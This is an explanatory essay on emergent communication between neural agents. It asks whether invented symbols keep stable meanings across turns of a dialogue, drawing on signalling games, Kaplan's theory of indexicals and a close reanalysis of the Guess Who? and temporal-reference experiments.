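# Do symbols invented by communicating agents keep their meanings? Context-dependence and compositionality in multi-turn emergent communication

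## How agents invent symbols and hold conversations

Emergent communication is a code that artificial agents, in this case neural networks, develop by training on a shared task. A researcher gives the agents a problem that neither can solve alone, lets them send symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and rewards them when they succeed. The symbols start with no meanings or rules of use. The agents develop both as they train, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) trace the field back to hand-crafted simulations and date its surge to 2016–2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward by trial and error.

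Some of this work aims to explain how human language arose, and some aims to build machines that can talk with people. Both require working out what the agents' symbols mean. The obvious way is to compile a dictionary by watching the agents and recording what each symbol goes with. This works only if a symbol keeps its meaning from one use to the next, which is a less safe assumption when agents exchange several messages in a row.

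### The signalling game

Most of these experiments build on a model that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. His example was Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution. A sender sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and hangs one or two lanterns in a church tower. A receiver, who sees the lanterns but not the British, prepares a defence on land or on the coast. Both win if the defence matches the route of attack.

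The sender needs a rule that maps states to signs, and the receiver needs a rule that maps signs to acts. With two states, two signs and two acts, each player has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. If land and sea are equally likely, two of the sixteen pairs succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time. In one of the perfect pairs, one lantern means land and two mean sea, and in the other these meanings are swapped. The symbols are arbitrary in the sense that nothing about the lanterns favours one pair over the other.

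Once the players have settled on a perfect pair, neither can do better by changing its own rule alone; game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. But useless codes can be equilibria too. If the sender hangs one lantern whatever happens, the receiver may as well ignore the tower, and then the sender has no reason to change. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, review these cases and their later history. Lewis had assumed rational players with beliefs about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that the same codes can arise without such beliefs through natural selection and, in some cases, through other processes that keep successful behaviour and drop the rest, such as reinforcement learning.

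Most neural agents in emergent communication research play the referential game, in which the sender must get the receiver to pick one object out of several. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) still describes it as the dominant paradigm in the field.

### Learning a code from reward

A neural sender does not start with a rule like "one if by land". It turns what it sees into a probability for each symbol in the vocabulary and draws one. Training has to shift those probabilities. The commonest method in the field's early years was REINFORCE, which changes the network's weights after each game in proportion to

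R · ∇ log π(m | s)

Here, s is what the sender sees, m is the symbol it drew, π(m | s) is the probability the network assigned to that symbol, and R is the reward. ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of m fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the sender more likely to choose the same symbol the next time it sees s, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The same update can be applied to the receiver's choices.

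The method depends heavily on luck. A sender may choose a useful symbol, but if the receiver misreads it, there is no reward and the sender becomes less likely to use it again. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where reward alone teaches the sender nothing. The sender sees a random bit and sends a one-bit message. The receiver sees its own random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two observed bits and the action is even or odd. Until the receiver uses the message, every message earns zero on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one.

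Their remedy, differentiable inter-agent learning or DIAL, connects the two networks during training. The sender passes a real number instead of a discrete symbol, so the receiver's error can flow back through the channel and correct the sender directly. That correction depends on what the receiver saw and did, and in the bit example it does not average out to zero. The difficulty is that real numbers can smuggle through far more than a symbol can. Foerster and colleagues therefore disturb the channel:

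- in training, the receiver gets logistic(m + noise), where m is the sender's number and the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ;
- at test time, it gets 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so noise changes middle values much more than extreme ones. The sender learns to push its numbers to the extremes, so little is lost when they are rounded at test time. According to the paper's calculation, the channel reliably carries only about one bit when σ is above 2.

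Without such pressure, agents can communicate less successfully when their code becomes discrete. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained agents with a related continuous approximation and saw communication success drop by up to 20% when they switched to discrete symbols at test time. They avoided this by also sending discrete symbols in training and using the continuous version only to compute the corrections. The drop matters to anyone trying to interpret the code, because they can read only the discrete symbols.

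### What several turns add

In the lantern game, only one agent has information to share, but a conversation requires each agent to need information from the other. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, designed a game called Task & Talk that meets this requirement. The answering agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible objects. The asking agent can't see the object, but only it knows the task, which is to report two of the three attributes, such as colour and shape. If the answerer knew the task, it could report the values without being asked. The asker sends a symbol and the answerer sends one back. Each message is a turn, and a question with its answer is a round. After two rounds, the asker names the two values.

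Both agents then receive a reward of +1 if the answer is right and −10 if it is wrong, and REINFORCE applies that reward to every symbol in the conversation. The reward has no term for consistency, so a symbol that changes meaning between the first and second rounds gets the same reward as a stable one if the asker gives the right answer.

In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) let the receiver decide when to end the conversation. The sender sees a photograph of a mammal, and the receiver has a list of dictionary-style descriptions. They trade messages for up to ten exchanges before the receiver guesses.

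To profit from a second answer, an agent has to retain something of the first. Most agents in these games do so with a recurrent state, a vector of numbers that the network rewrites at every turn:

hₜ = f(x, mₜ, hₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the agent's private input, such as its task or its image, and mₜ is the message that arrives at turn t. The vector hₜ₋₁ is the state from the previous turn, and hₜ is the new state. The function f is a trained part of the network, usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a long short-term memory (LSTM), two standard designs that control how much of the old state is kept. The state before the first turn is either all zeros or a learned vector. The agent's next symbol, or its final guess, depends on hₜ. Some agents take in x only at the start, and some also feed their own last message back into the state.

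For two turns, the formula becomes h₂ = f(x, m₂, f(x, m₁, h₀)), so the second state depends on the first message. An agent that receives the same m₂ after different first messages can therefore end up in different states and act differently. The vector can be small. Kottur and colleagues used 50 numbers, and the receiver in the mammal game used 64.

Some agents have no such memory. Evtimova and colleagues built a sender without one so that each of its messages would depend only on the photograph and the receiver's latest message. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) adapts their game from photographs to audio clips and also uses a sender without memory.

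In one game from the DIAL experiments, two agents with memory each see a handwritten digit from 0 to 9. They exchange one bit per step, and at the fifth step each must name the other's digit. The four bits they have received by then allow sixteen combinations, enough to identify ten digits, though a single bit can only separate the digits into two groups. Agents trained with DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal performance, while agents that learned from reward alone failed. In the successful code, a 1 has to mark a different group of digits at some steps than at others. If it marked the same group at every step, the last three bits would repeat the first, and the receiver could not tell ten digits apart. The receiver therefore has to distinguish the steps in its recurrent state.

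### Two sides of a symbol's meaning

Researchers cannot ask these agents what a symbol means, so they measure its meaning, which they can do in two places.

For the sender, a symbol's meaning is the set of states in which the sender uses it. To measure this, a researcher records many games and estimates P(s | m), the probability of each state s given that the sender sent symbol m. For the receiver, a symbol's meaning is its effect on what the receiver does next. To measure this, the researcher changes only the symbol and checks whether the receiver's actions change.

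A signal's meaning can differ depending on whether we read it backward, to what causes it, or forward, to the circumstances in which acting on it is beneficial. Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss a sense organ that sends the same signal for nutritious flies and harmless specks because it cannot distinguish them. The signal means "fly or speck" when read backward and "fly" when read forward. They see no need to choose one of these as the real meaning.

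The gap can be even wider among neural agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the sender's half of communication positive signalling and the receiver's half positive listening. They trained agents on simple two-player games in which each agent could send a message before acting. In one setting, the messages reliably indicated the sender's next action but did not influence the other agent. A dictionary compiled from the sender's behaviour would have seemed sound, but it would not have shown that the receiver ignored the messages.

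They also show how a test of listening can fail to detect it. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, the other always picks the best reply, and the payoffs are drawn anew for each game. The second agent uses the message, but the best reply to a given message is one action in some games and the other action in the rest, so over many games the message and the action show no correlation. Averaging over the turns of a conversation can hide a message's influence in the same way.

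### The first dictionaries

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, made an early and influential attempt to interpret such a code. Their sender and receiver saw the same two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars, but only the sender's input identified the target. The sender sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver chose a photograph. After 50,000 training games with REINFORCE, the receiver chose the target 99 to 100% of the time.

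To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender most often used for them and compared the groups with 20 everyday categories, such as mammals, vehicles and weapons. Their measure, purity, is the share of objects that belong to the majority category of their group. For example, if one symbol covers seven mammals and three vehicles, seven of the ten count. In the best case, the sender used 58 symbols and purity was 46%, against 19% for a random assignment. A simpler sender used just two symbols, which seemed to divide objects roughly into living and non-living things, and still won 99% of its games. When the researchers also trained a sender to label images with their ordinary names, purity rose to 70%. People who saw only the matching English word then picked the right picture 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

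Lazaridou and colleagues took the results as tentative evidence that symbols stood for general concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) undermined that reading in *How agents see things*. They rebuilt the game, trained agents on photographs as before, and then tested them on pairs of random noise images, which contain no mammals or vehicles to name. The agents still succeeded in 95% of games, or 87% if they had trained on a harder version in which sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. When they made the other noise image in each pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. If the sender had named each image separately, its symbol would often have changed too, but surely in fewer pairs than that. It is more likely, as Bouchacourt and Baroni argue, that the sender compared the two images and signalled some low-level difference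 between them. What a symbol meant therefore depended on the image shown alongside the target. The earlier finding of purity well above chance is compatible with this.

Matching symbols to visible features is still a standard way to interpret an invented code. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports 100,000 interactions about photographs of celebrities and tallies which symbols occurred with which attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. The symbols corresponded to bundles of correlated attributes rather than single concepts.

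Such a tally pools all occurrences of a symbol. A game with one message has no earlier turns to consider, but in a conversation the same symbol may open or close the exchange, or follow different answers, and the receiving agent's recurrent state differs each time. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (Jorge, Kågebäck and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that identify a face through yes-or-no questions, and notes that recurrent networks allow questions to have different meanings in each round. Lazaridou and Baroni warn in their survey that researchers cannot trust agents to use symbols consistently across contexts and turns. A symbol that matches a category when an agent first sends it may therefore not match that category for the rest of the conversation.

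## What it means for a symbol to keep its meaning

As a conversation goes on, agents learn more about the problem and move on to new topics. Either can make a symbol's meaning seem to change when it hasn't, so a definition of stable meaning has to exclude the effects of both.

### Stability for questions and for statements

Suppose an answering agent has a private input x, such as an image. After some history h it receives a question symbol q, and it replies with a(x, q, h). If the network draws its replies at random, a stands for the probabilities of the possible replies. The meaning of q is the whole pattern of replies it gets across the possible inputs. That meaning is stable if the history makes no difference:

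a(x, q, h) = a(x, q) for every h

Different images should get different replies, since the purpose of a question is to tell images apart. A question is unstable only if the same image gets a different reply after a different conversation.

For a symbol that states something, the definition looks at the sender. Let z be the state that the sender describes and s the symbol it uses. The symbol is stable if

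p(s | z, h) = p(s | z) for every h

This means that a sender in the same state is equally likely to use s whatever came before.

It is tempting to compare the reverse probabilities, p(z | s, h) and p(z | s), because a dictionary of an invented code usually lists the states that go with each symbol. But that comparison misleads. Suppose the sender has a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, all equally likely. It reports the colour and then the shape, and it uses s for circles and never for squares. A receiver that knows only s should give the red circle a probability of 1/2. A receiver that has already learned that the object is red should give it a probability of 1. Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

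p(z | s, h) = p(s | z, h) · p(z | h) / p(s | h)

The factor p(s | z, h) describes how the sender uses the symbol, and p(z | h) describes what the history had already revealed about the state. Any informative message changes p(z | h). In the example, the receiver's beliefs changed, but s still meant "circle".

The same example shows that the definition needs care. The sender's first message is about colour, so it never uses s there. For a red circle, the probability of s rises from 0 to 1 between the first message and the second, even though the sender uses s only for circles. A fair comparison keeps the topic constant, for instance by looking only at messages about shape. If the topics are unknown, a researcher can instead compare how likely s is for different states. If, for example, s is three times as likely for one state as for another after every history in which s occurs, it separates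 the two states in the same way each time.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use a single number for a closely related check. In their game, each of two agents has a private state with three possible values. Each also sees a number, its context, which it needs for its own actions but not for describing its state. Wu and Xiao want the message to depend on the state alone. In the notation used here, with c for the context, their test is

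I(s; c | z) ≈ 0

The left side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the context reveals about the message to someone who already knows the sender's state. It is zero exactly when p(s | z, c) = p(s | z), which has the same form as the definition of a stable statement. If the context c were replaced with the history, it would measure how far a symbol falls short of stability. Because it is an average, a symbol that changes meaning only after rare histories would hardly affect it.

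No experiment can check every history h. With ten question symbols and ten answers, there are 100 possible first rounds and 10,000 possible two-round histories, and trained agents produce only some of them. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) measures context-independence without using histories, with a score that is high when each concept has one symbol of its own.

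### Kinds of variation

A doctor may ask whether it hurts to breathe only after the patient mentions chest pain. The choice of question depends on the history, but the question would mean the same to a patient with a sprained ankle. In adaptive choice, h affects which q the asker sends, but a(x, q, h) does not change with h for any given x and q. Adaptive choice is easy to mistake for instability because a question that the asker sends only after certain answers will appear with an unusual selection of images.

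Under turn-dependence, a symbol's meaning changes, but predictably. The reply depends on the history only through the round number, t, so a(x, q, h) = a(x, q, t). The meaning of a 1 in the four-bit code for handwritten digits varied at least this much. To read such a code, a person needs a separate dictionary for each round. Under history-dependence, even these dictionaries are not enough, because two conversations of the same length but with different contents can lead to different replies to the same question about the same image.

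The word "yes" has a familiar kind of history-dependence. After "Is it red?" it describes a different set of objects than after "Is it round?", so it is unstable by the strict equation. But its meaning depends only on the question just asked, and an answerer without memory can use it correctly because that question is its current input. A dictionary can handle this by listing a meaning for each pair of question and answer.

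A symbol's meaning may also depend on the alternatives in view, as the meaning of "the big one" does. The agents that could still play when researchers replaced photographs with noise appeared to use symbols this way. In *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023), simulated agents reached near-perfect accuracy with signals that were ambiguous out of context. The senders apparently had to be aware of the context, but the receivers did not always need to know how to resolve ambiguity, because the surroundings limited what they could choose. In the definitions above, the visible alternatives belong to x or z, so a symbol's meaning can vary with them and still be stable across histories.

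The definitions also describe one agent at a time. If two agents take turns asking, each may use A consistently but mean something different by it. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies don't check whether agents share interpretations as long as they coordinate successfully. Wu and Xiao look for these differences, or dialects, by comparing agents paired with their trained partners to agents paired with copies of themselves. Two agents with different dialects may work well together, but either would misread a copy of itself.

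Finally, a code can drift during training. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) notes that the agents' protocol and language evolve as they interact and learn. Each update to a network's weights can change a(x, q, h), so pooling games from early and late in training may mix several codes that were each stable for a time. A test of stability therefore has to use agents with frozen weights.

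### Three codes that work equally well

Suppose four equally likely images differ in two binary features, x₁ and x₂. The answerer sees one image, and the asker has two questions to identify it. For each question, the asker sends A or B and the answerer replies 0 or 1. Two binary replies can distinguish at most four images, so the asker has to learn a different feature from each reply.

In the fixed code, A asks for x₁ and B asks for x₂, and the asker sends A and then B in every game. In the turn code, the symbols have those meanings in the first round and swap them in the second, so the asker sends the same symbol twice. In the back-pointing code, the asker first sends A to ask for x₁ or B to ask for x₂, and then sends A, which now asks for "the other feature".

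| Code | Games | A in round one | A in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A, B | x₁ | does not occur |
| Turn | A, A or B, B | x₁ | x₂ |
| Back-pointing | A, A or B, A | x₁ | x₂ after A, x₁ after B |

All three codes succeed every time, so the reward does not favor any of them. The answerer needs no memory under the fixed code, but must remember the round number under the turn code and the first question under the back-pointing code.

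The codes also look very different in a dictionary. Suppose a researcher records many games and counts how often the reply to A matches each feature. If a code has two types of game, each is equally common. A reply about one feature matches the other feature 50% of the time by chance. In the fixed code, replies to A match x₁ 100% of the time and x₂ 50% of the time. In the turn code, replies to A match each feature 75% of the time, and so do replies to B. The two symbols appear to have the same vague meaning until the researcher sorts the replies by round, which shows that each symbol matches one feature 100% of the time in each round. In the back-pointing code, replies to A match x₁ 83% of the time and x₂ 67% of the time. Sorting by round makes the meaning of A clear only in the first round. In the second, replies to A still match each feature 75% of the time until the researcher also sorts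 by the first question.

Sorting can't distinguish the two codes if the games where they differ never occur. If the asker always happens to open with A, the turn code and the back-pointing code produce the same record, in which the asker sends A twice and receives x₁ and then x₂. The codes differ only when A follows B. The asker is then requesting x₂ a second time under the turn code, but x₁ under the back-pointing code. Agents using the turn code would never send B and then A on their own, because it wastes a question, so a researcher has to stage that conversation.

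Records of the fixed code have a similar gap because A always comes first and B always second. An answerer that ignored the symbols and reported x₁ and then x₂ would produce the same records. A perfect dictionary is therefore weak evidence of stability when each symbol occurs in only one position.

### A standing rule or several meanings

In the back-pointing code, the asker uses A to request x₁ in some places and x₂ in others. Yet a person could learn how to use A from one rule: it requests the first feature on the list that the asker hasn't requested yet. This rule covers an opening A as well as an A that follows A or B. A is still unstable under the strict definition, so we should distinguish what a symbol picks out on each occasion from the rule behind it.

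Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, distinguishes the content of words such as "I", "here" and "yesterday", which philosophers call indexicals, from their character. A word's content is what it contributes to what someone says on a particular occasion. Its character is the rule of the language that fixes its content in each context, which Kaplan represents as a function from contexts to contents. For "I", the rule is that it refers to the speaker or writer. When Mary and John both say "I am a philosopher", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, they use a sentence with one character to say different things, so one of them may be right and the other wrong.

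A speaker may have to change the word to keep the content the same. Kaplan takes an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone who said something yesterday using the word "today" must use "yesterday" to say the same thing now. The turn code works the same way. An asker sends B to ask for x₂ in the first round and A to ask for it in the second.

Homographs such as "bank" and "bat" vary for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ambiguous word has a fixed, limited number of conventional meanings, while an indexical seems to have one conventional meaning and a virtually unlimited number of contents. Someone who knows what "you" means can understand it when a stranger says it, but knowing that "bank" can mean a place that holds money does not help anyone work out that it can also mean the side of a river.

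Earlier conversation can be part of the context that a rule uses. In the usual account of Kaplan's theory, a context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. Lewis, the philosopher behind the lantern game, gave a longer list in *General Semantics* (1970). He treated much of meaning as a function from a package of eight items to whatever an expression picks out. One of the eight is a segment of previous discourse, which he included for sentences like "The aforementioned pig is Porky." A symbol for "the other feature" can likewise have a standing rule that uses earlier conversation.

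But Lewis also allowed these functions to be arbitrarily irregular, which is too permissive for invented codes. Any history-dependent symbol has some function from histories to contents, even if it is only a list with a separate entry for each history, so by that standard every homograph would be an indexical. It is more useful to distinguish rules from memorised lists, because only a rule covers histories that the agent has never met.

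The two-feature game is too small to test this, because A has only two possible contents in the second round and an answerer could have memorised both. A researcher could add a third feature, x₃, with a question C that asks for it, and leave the games B, A, A and C, A, A out of training. An answerer that has learned "the first feature not yet asked about" should take the last A to ask for x₃ in the first of these games and for x₂ in the second. An answerer that always gives x₃ in the third round would get the second game wrong, and one that gives x₂ whenever A follows A would get the first wrong.

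Wu and Xiao apply Kaplan's terms to invented codes and include a test of this kind. They train their agents on six context values and then test them on three new ones, to see whether a stable rule for encoding the sender's state carries over. They say the rule corresponds to Kaplan's character, and the state it refers to, which varies with the sender, corresponds to his content. They call the match structural rather than formal, because Kaplan's theory is about what makes a statement true and theirs is about statistical regularities.

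Even for English, theorists disagree about whether a word has several meanings or a single rule for using context. "He" can go with a pointing gesture, or it can refer back to an earlier word, as in "Johnny was riding a bike. He was having a good time." Kaplan sometimes called these uses two homonymous words, while most theorists see one word. Peters and colleagues separate semantics, the study of literal meaning, from pragmatics, the study of what context contributes. Researchers studying an invented code have only the agents' behaviour to help them tell literal meaning from the contribution of context.

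### Messages that mean "the same as earlier"

Researchers have looked for several kinds of pointing words in invented codes. *Speaking Your Language* (2024) describes agents that refer to objects by relative position, as in "next to", and finds that people can interpret their code. *Anaphoric Structure Emerges Between Neural Networks* (2023) deals with sentences in which a later word, or a gap where a pronoun could stand, points back to an earlier word. References to past events are the closest to the back-pointing code, and *It's About Time* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2026) investigates when agents develop them.

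The experiments use a referential game in which each object has eight attributes, each with eight possible values. The sender describes a target in up to five characters from a vocabulary of 26, and the receiver must find it among ten distractors. In the temporal version of the game, the target has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of repeating one from the last eight games. The distractors are always random. The history is therefore a series of short games in which only the sender speaks, not a series of questions and answers.

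A standard sender cannot detect that a target is a repeat, because its network processes each game separately. Lipinski and colleagues fed the network 128 games as one sequence instead of in parallel, so that the state of an LSTM carried over from each game to the next. They gave the receiver a similar module that runs over the messages, so it can retain information from earlier games. A third design combined the standard and sequential networks. They also trained some agents of every type with an extra objective, which was for the receiver to predict how many games ago the target last appeared.

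To detect a reference to the past, they counted, for each message m, how often the target was the same as the one n games earlier:

M(m) = 100 × (uses of m for a target that repeats the one n games back) / (all uses of m)

A plain name for an object can also score highly here because the object keeps coming back. Lipinski and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence x, y, z, y, y, y, x and n = 1. The fifth and sixth objects each repeat the one before. If the sender uses a message only for those two, the message scores 100%. If it also uses the message for the y right after z, the score falls to 66%. If it uses the message for every y, the score is 50%. Lipinski and colleagues accepted only messages that scored 100%.

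No standard agents developed such a message, with or without the extra objective. This is expected, since nothing in their input distinguishes a repeat from a new object. All the purely sequential agents developed one, as did 97 to 99% of the combined agents. Both kinds did so even when they trained on the ordinary game, in which fewer than 1% of targets are repeats. Agents with the necessary memory therefore almost always used it to signal repeats without a special reward.

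The threshold is less strict than it looks, because a message that the sender uses only once or twice could score 100% by luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for one message from the combined design, the sequence 25, 6, 9, 3, 2. Lipinski and colleagues tested the agents on a series in which each object appeared ten times. For twelve different objects, the sender used a distinct message at the first appearance and this sequence for the other nine. It used the sequence 108 times in all, always for a repeat. Since nine in ten targets in this series were repeats, a sender using the sequence at random would get this result about once in 90,000 tries.

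By the strict definition this message is unstable, because its probability for the same object is zero at the object's first appearance and one afterwards. But its character, "the same as last time", appears to be constant, and its content is whichever object that was. The agents had learned the message in one version of the game and reused it in another with a different set of objects, so they probably had not memorised a list of twelve meanings. That makes the message an indexical rather than a homograph. The receivers also seem to have coped with such references, since most messages that pointed four games back led to the right choice more than 90% of the time. A more direct test would keep such a message the same, change the earlier ones, and check whether the receiver picks a different object.

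The benefit to the agents is less clear. Lipinski and colleagues call these references advantageous, but they found no increase in accuracy from using them. All agents scored above 95% in the ordinary game. In the harder versions, where a distractor differs from the target in only one attribute, average accuracy rose from about 72% without repeats to 85% with them, but the standard agents improved just as much. The messages could save effort if they were shorter than full descriptions, but training did not penalize length.

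References to the past can also distort measurements of the rest of a code. Topographic similarity, a common measure of compositionality, is higher when similar objects get similar messages. The agents scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while earlier work treats 0.4 as high. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that the references may have lowered the scores, because a message for "the same as last time" describes none of the object's attributes and so acts as noise in the measure.

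## Words that change meaning between questions: the Guess Who? experiment

"The same as last time" referred to an earlier game. In a question-and-answer game, the meaning of a question can also depend on earlier turns of the same conversation. Jorge and colleagues tested for this in 2016 and concluded that their agents could create homographs. This is probably true of some of the agents, but part of the evidence they give is about something other than homographs.

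### The game and the agents

In the board game Guess Who?, each player has one character from a set of 24 drawn faces and tries to identify the other player's character by asking yes-or-no questions about its appearance. Jorge and colleagues turned this into a cooperative game with fixed roles. The asker sees two or four faces picked at random from the 24, and the answerer sees only the target, which is one of them. The asker sends one word from a vocabulary of two, four or eight words, and the answerer replies yes or no. The asker gets one question when it sees two faces and two questions when it sees four. It then guesses the target, and both agents receive a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also trained agents on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

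The two agents have the same design but share no weights. At every step, an agent takes in what it sees, its partner's latest message and its own previous action. It turns each into a vector of 256 numbers and adds them. The sum goes through two layers of gated recurrent units, which carry their states forward to the next step. The last part of the network estimates the reward for each possible guess and gives each word a score.

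Jorge and colleagues trained the agents with DIAL, which they adapted from single bits to whole vocabularies. During training, the sender adds noise to its word scores, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one, and sends all of these numbers to the receiver. At test time, the receiver gets a 1 for the highest-scoring word and a 0 for every other word.

With too little noise, the agents packed extra information into the in-between values and lost it at test time, but with too much they risked learning nothing. Jorge and colleagues therefore started with a standard deviation of 0.1 and raised it steadily to 1. In the game with four faces and two words, agents trained this way learned faster and finished with better scores than agents trained with constant noise at any of four levels.

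The test-time rule also makes the agents' replies easier to interpret. An agent that always sends its highest-scoring word gives the same reply whenever its inputs and recurrent state are the same. If the answerer replies differently to the same question about the same face, something earlier in the conversation must have caused the change.

### How well two fixed words can do

If the asker has only two words, A and B, each with a fixed meaning, the answers sort the 24 faces into four groups: yes to both, no to both, yes only to A, and yes only to B. The agents do best when each group has six faces.

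In the game with two faces, the asker can see both candidates and choose whichever word separates them. It has to guess only if they belong to the same group. Of the 23 faces that could appear next to the target, 18 are in other groups and 5 are in the target's own, so the best possible score is

18/23 + (1/2)(5/23) ≈ 0.89

In the game with four faces, the asker can send both words and learn which group the target is in. Its chance of winning then depends on how many of the other three faces are in that group. There are 1,771 ways to choose three faces from 23. In 816 of them, none of the three is in the target's group, and the asker is certain to win. One is in 765 of them, two are in 180, and all three are in 10, which leaves the asker to guess among two, three or four faces. The best possible score is therefore

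(816 + 765/2 + 180/3 + 10/4) / 1771 ≈ 0.71

No choice of questions can improve on this. If A has a fixed meaning, sending it twice gets the same reply both times, and the asker learns nothing from the second. Sending B and then A gives the same information as A and then B. The asker therefore has only one useful pair of questions, whatever faces it holds, and that pair separates all four faces in only about 12% of deals.

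The restriction disappears if words can change meaning between rounds. For instance, A might mean "dark hair?" in the first round and "glasses?" in the second, while B means "hat?" and then "beard?". The asker now has four questions instead of two, and using A twice is no longer a waste. It can ask about dark hair or a hat, then about glasses or a beard, depending on the faces it sees.

Jorge and colleagues point out that this raises the ceiling above 0.71, but they do not calculate by how much. One can get a lower bound from a code that gives each face a random yes or no for each word in each round. A good asker would win about 83% of games, averaged over all the ways such a code can split four faces. Some codes must do at least as well as the average, so two words that change meaning with the round can reach at least 0.83.

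### Scores above the ceiling

The agents' scores in the two-face game fit these calculations. With two words, they scored close to 0.89. With four or eight words they did better, as one would expect even if each word's meaning were fixed, because more questions divide the faces more finely.

In the game with four faces, the agents with two words scored above 0.71 in some evaluations. Jorge and colleagues infer that the agents had learned to interpret a question differently depending on whether it came first or second, or on which question came before it.

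This is the best evidence in the experiment because it doesn't depend on working out what A and B mean. The argument requires only that two words with fixed meanings could not score so high. The game with two faces is also a rough check. It has only one question, so no earlier turn could have changed the question's meaning, and the agents with two words stayed close to their ceiling.

The strength of the evidence depends on how far above 0.71 the scores were and how often they exceeded it, and "some of the evaluations" is vague on both points. Jorge and colleagues do not say how many games an evaluation contained. If it was 1,000, chance alone could easily raise a score by a percentage point or two, and across many evaluations this would happen a few times. Training was also unstable. Jorge and colleagues ran each version of the four-face game twelve times. In one run with four words, the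 agents never learned anything, and in three others (two with four words and one with eight), they learned a partly successful code and then lost it.

Even a score clearly above the ceiling would not show whether the words' meanings depended on the round or on the previous question. Dependence on the round alone allows a score of at least 0.83, so a score a little over 0.71 is no reason to assume anything more complicated.

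The attempted translations of the questions don't show which of the two possibilities is right, because the examples come from the game with two faces. There, A seemed to ask whether the top of the head was very light or very dark. B was harder to interpret, but might have asked whether the cheeks and ears were free of hair, or whether the hair around them was very light. The asker could not tell apart two faces that both got a "no" to A and a "yes" to B. The translations also cover only opening questions. If the agents with four faces changed their words' meanings in the second round, a dictionary made from their opening questions would have been wrong for half of each conversation.

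With four faces, the agents did about equally well whether they had two, four or eight words, although eight words with fixed meanings should work far better than two. Suppose each of eight words gets a random but permanent yes or no for each face. The asker looks for a word that splits the four faces into two pairs, then for a word that separates the remaining pair. On average, this finds the target in about 99% of games. If the agents with eight words scored much like those with two, they must have fallen well short of that. The vocabulary was large enough, so the difficulty of learning a good code apparently held them back.

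### Taking away the answerer's memory

Jorge and colleagues also tested memory directly in the game with four faces, two rounds and eight words. They compared agents whose answerer carried its recurrent state from one step to the next with agents whose answerer did not. Both kinds of answerer could see the face and the current question. Averaged over six runs, the agents did better when the answerer kept its recurrent state.

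The answerer suits this test better than the asker, which needs memory in any case because it has to combine two answers before it guesses. The answerer only replies to questions, so if every question has a fixed meaning, it needs only the face and the current question to reply correctly. It did better with memory, which suggests that its replies depended on earlier turns, as one would expect if the words were homographs.

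That argument is stronger than the one Jorge and colleagues spell out. They write that memory allows the agents to create homographs, such as the English word "rock", which can mean a style of music or a stone. But agents that can create homographs may not do so. The test is relevant to homographs because an answerer with fixed meanings has nothing to gain from memory.

The link is uncertain because memory might help the answerer in another way. By the time the second question arrives, an answerer with memory has already processed the face once, and its recurrent state may hold a better description than it could form in a single step. It would then make fewer mistakes in the second round, and some of its replies would change, but only because it had become better at answering the same question.

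The test also removes two kinds of information at once, because an answerer with no memory has access to neither the asker's earlier messages nor the round number. Kottur and colleagues reset their answerer's state specifically so that it could not tell the rounds apart. A drop in performance in Guess Who? could therefore mean that the answerer had used the earlier question to interpret the later one, or only that it had kept track of the round.

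It also matters whether the answerer trained without memory or lost it only during testing. An answerer that trained without memory could have learned a code that did not need any, while one that lost its memory afterwards would be stuck with a code that might rely on it. Jorge and colleagues say only that they compared models "with and without an incoming state". Kågebäck (2018), in *Word Representations for Emergent Communication and Natural Language Processing*, plots both versions over 50,000 training episodes and labels one of them "Carried state blocked". The plot suggests that each version trained under its own condition, but neither text rules out that the researchers trained a single model and blocked its memory at each test, which could have produced a similar plot.

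If the blocked answerer did train that way, its lower score doesn't mean that the game required shifting meanings. The 0.71 ceiling applies to two words, and these agents had eight, enough for a nearly perfect code with fixed meanings. More likely, agents with memory found a good code more easily. That code may have used shifting meanings, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

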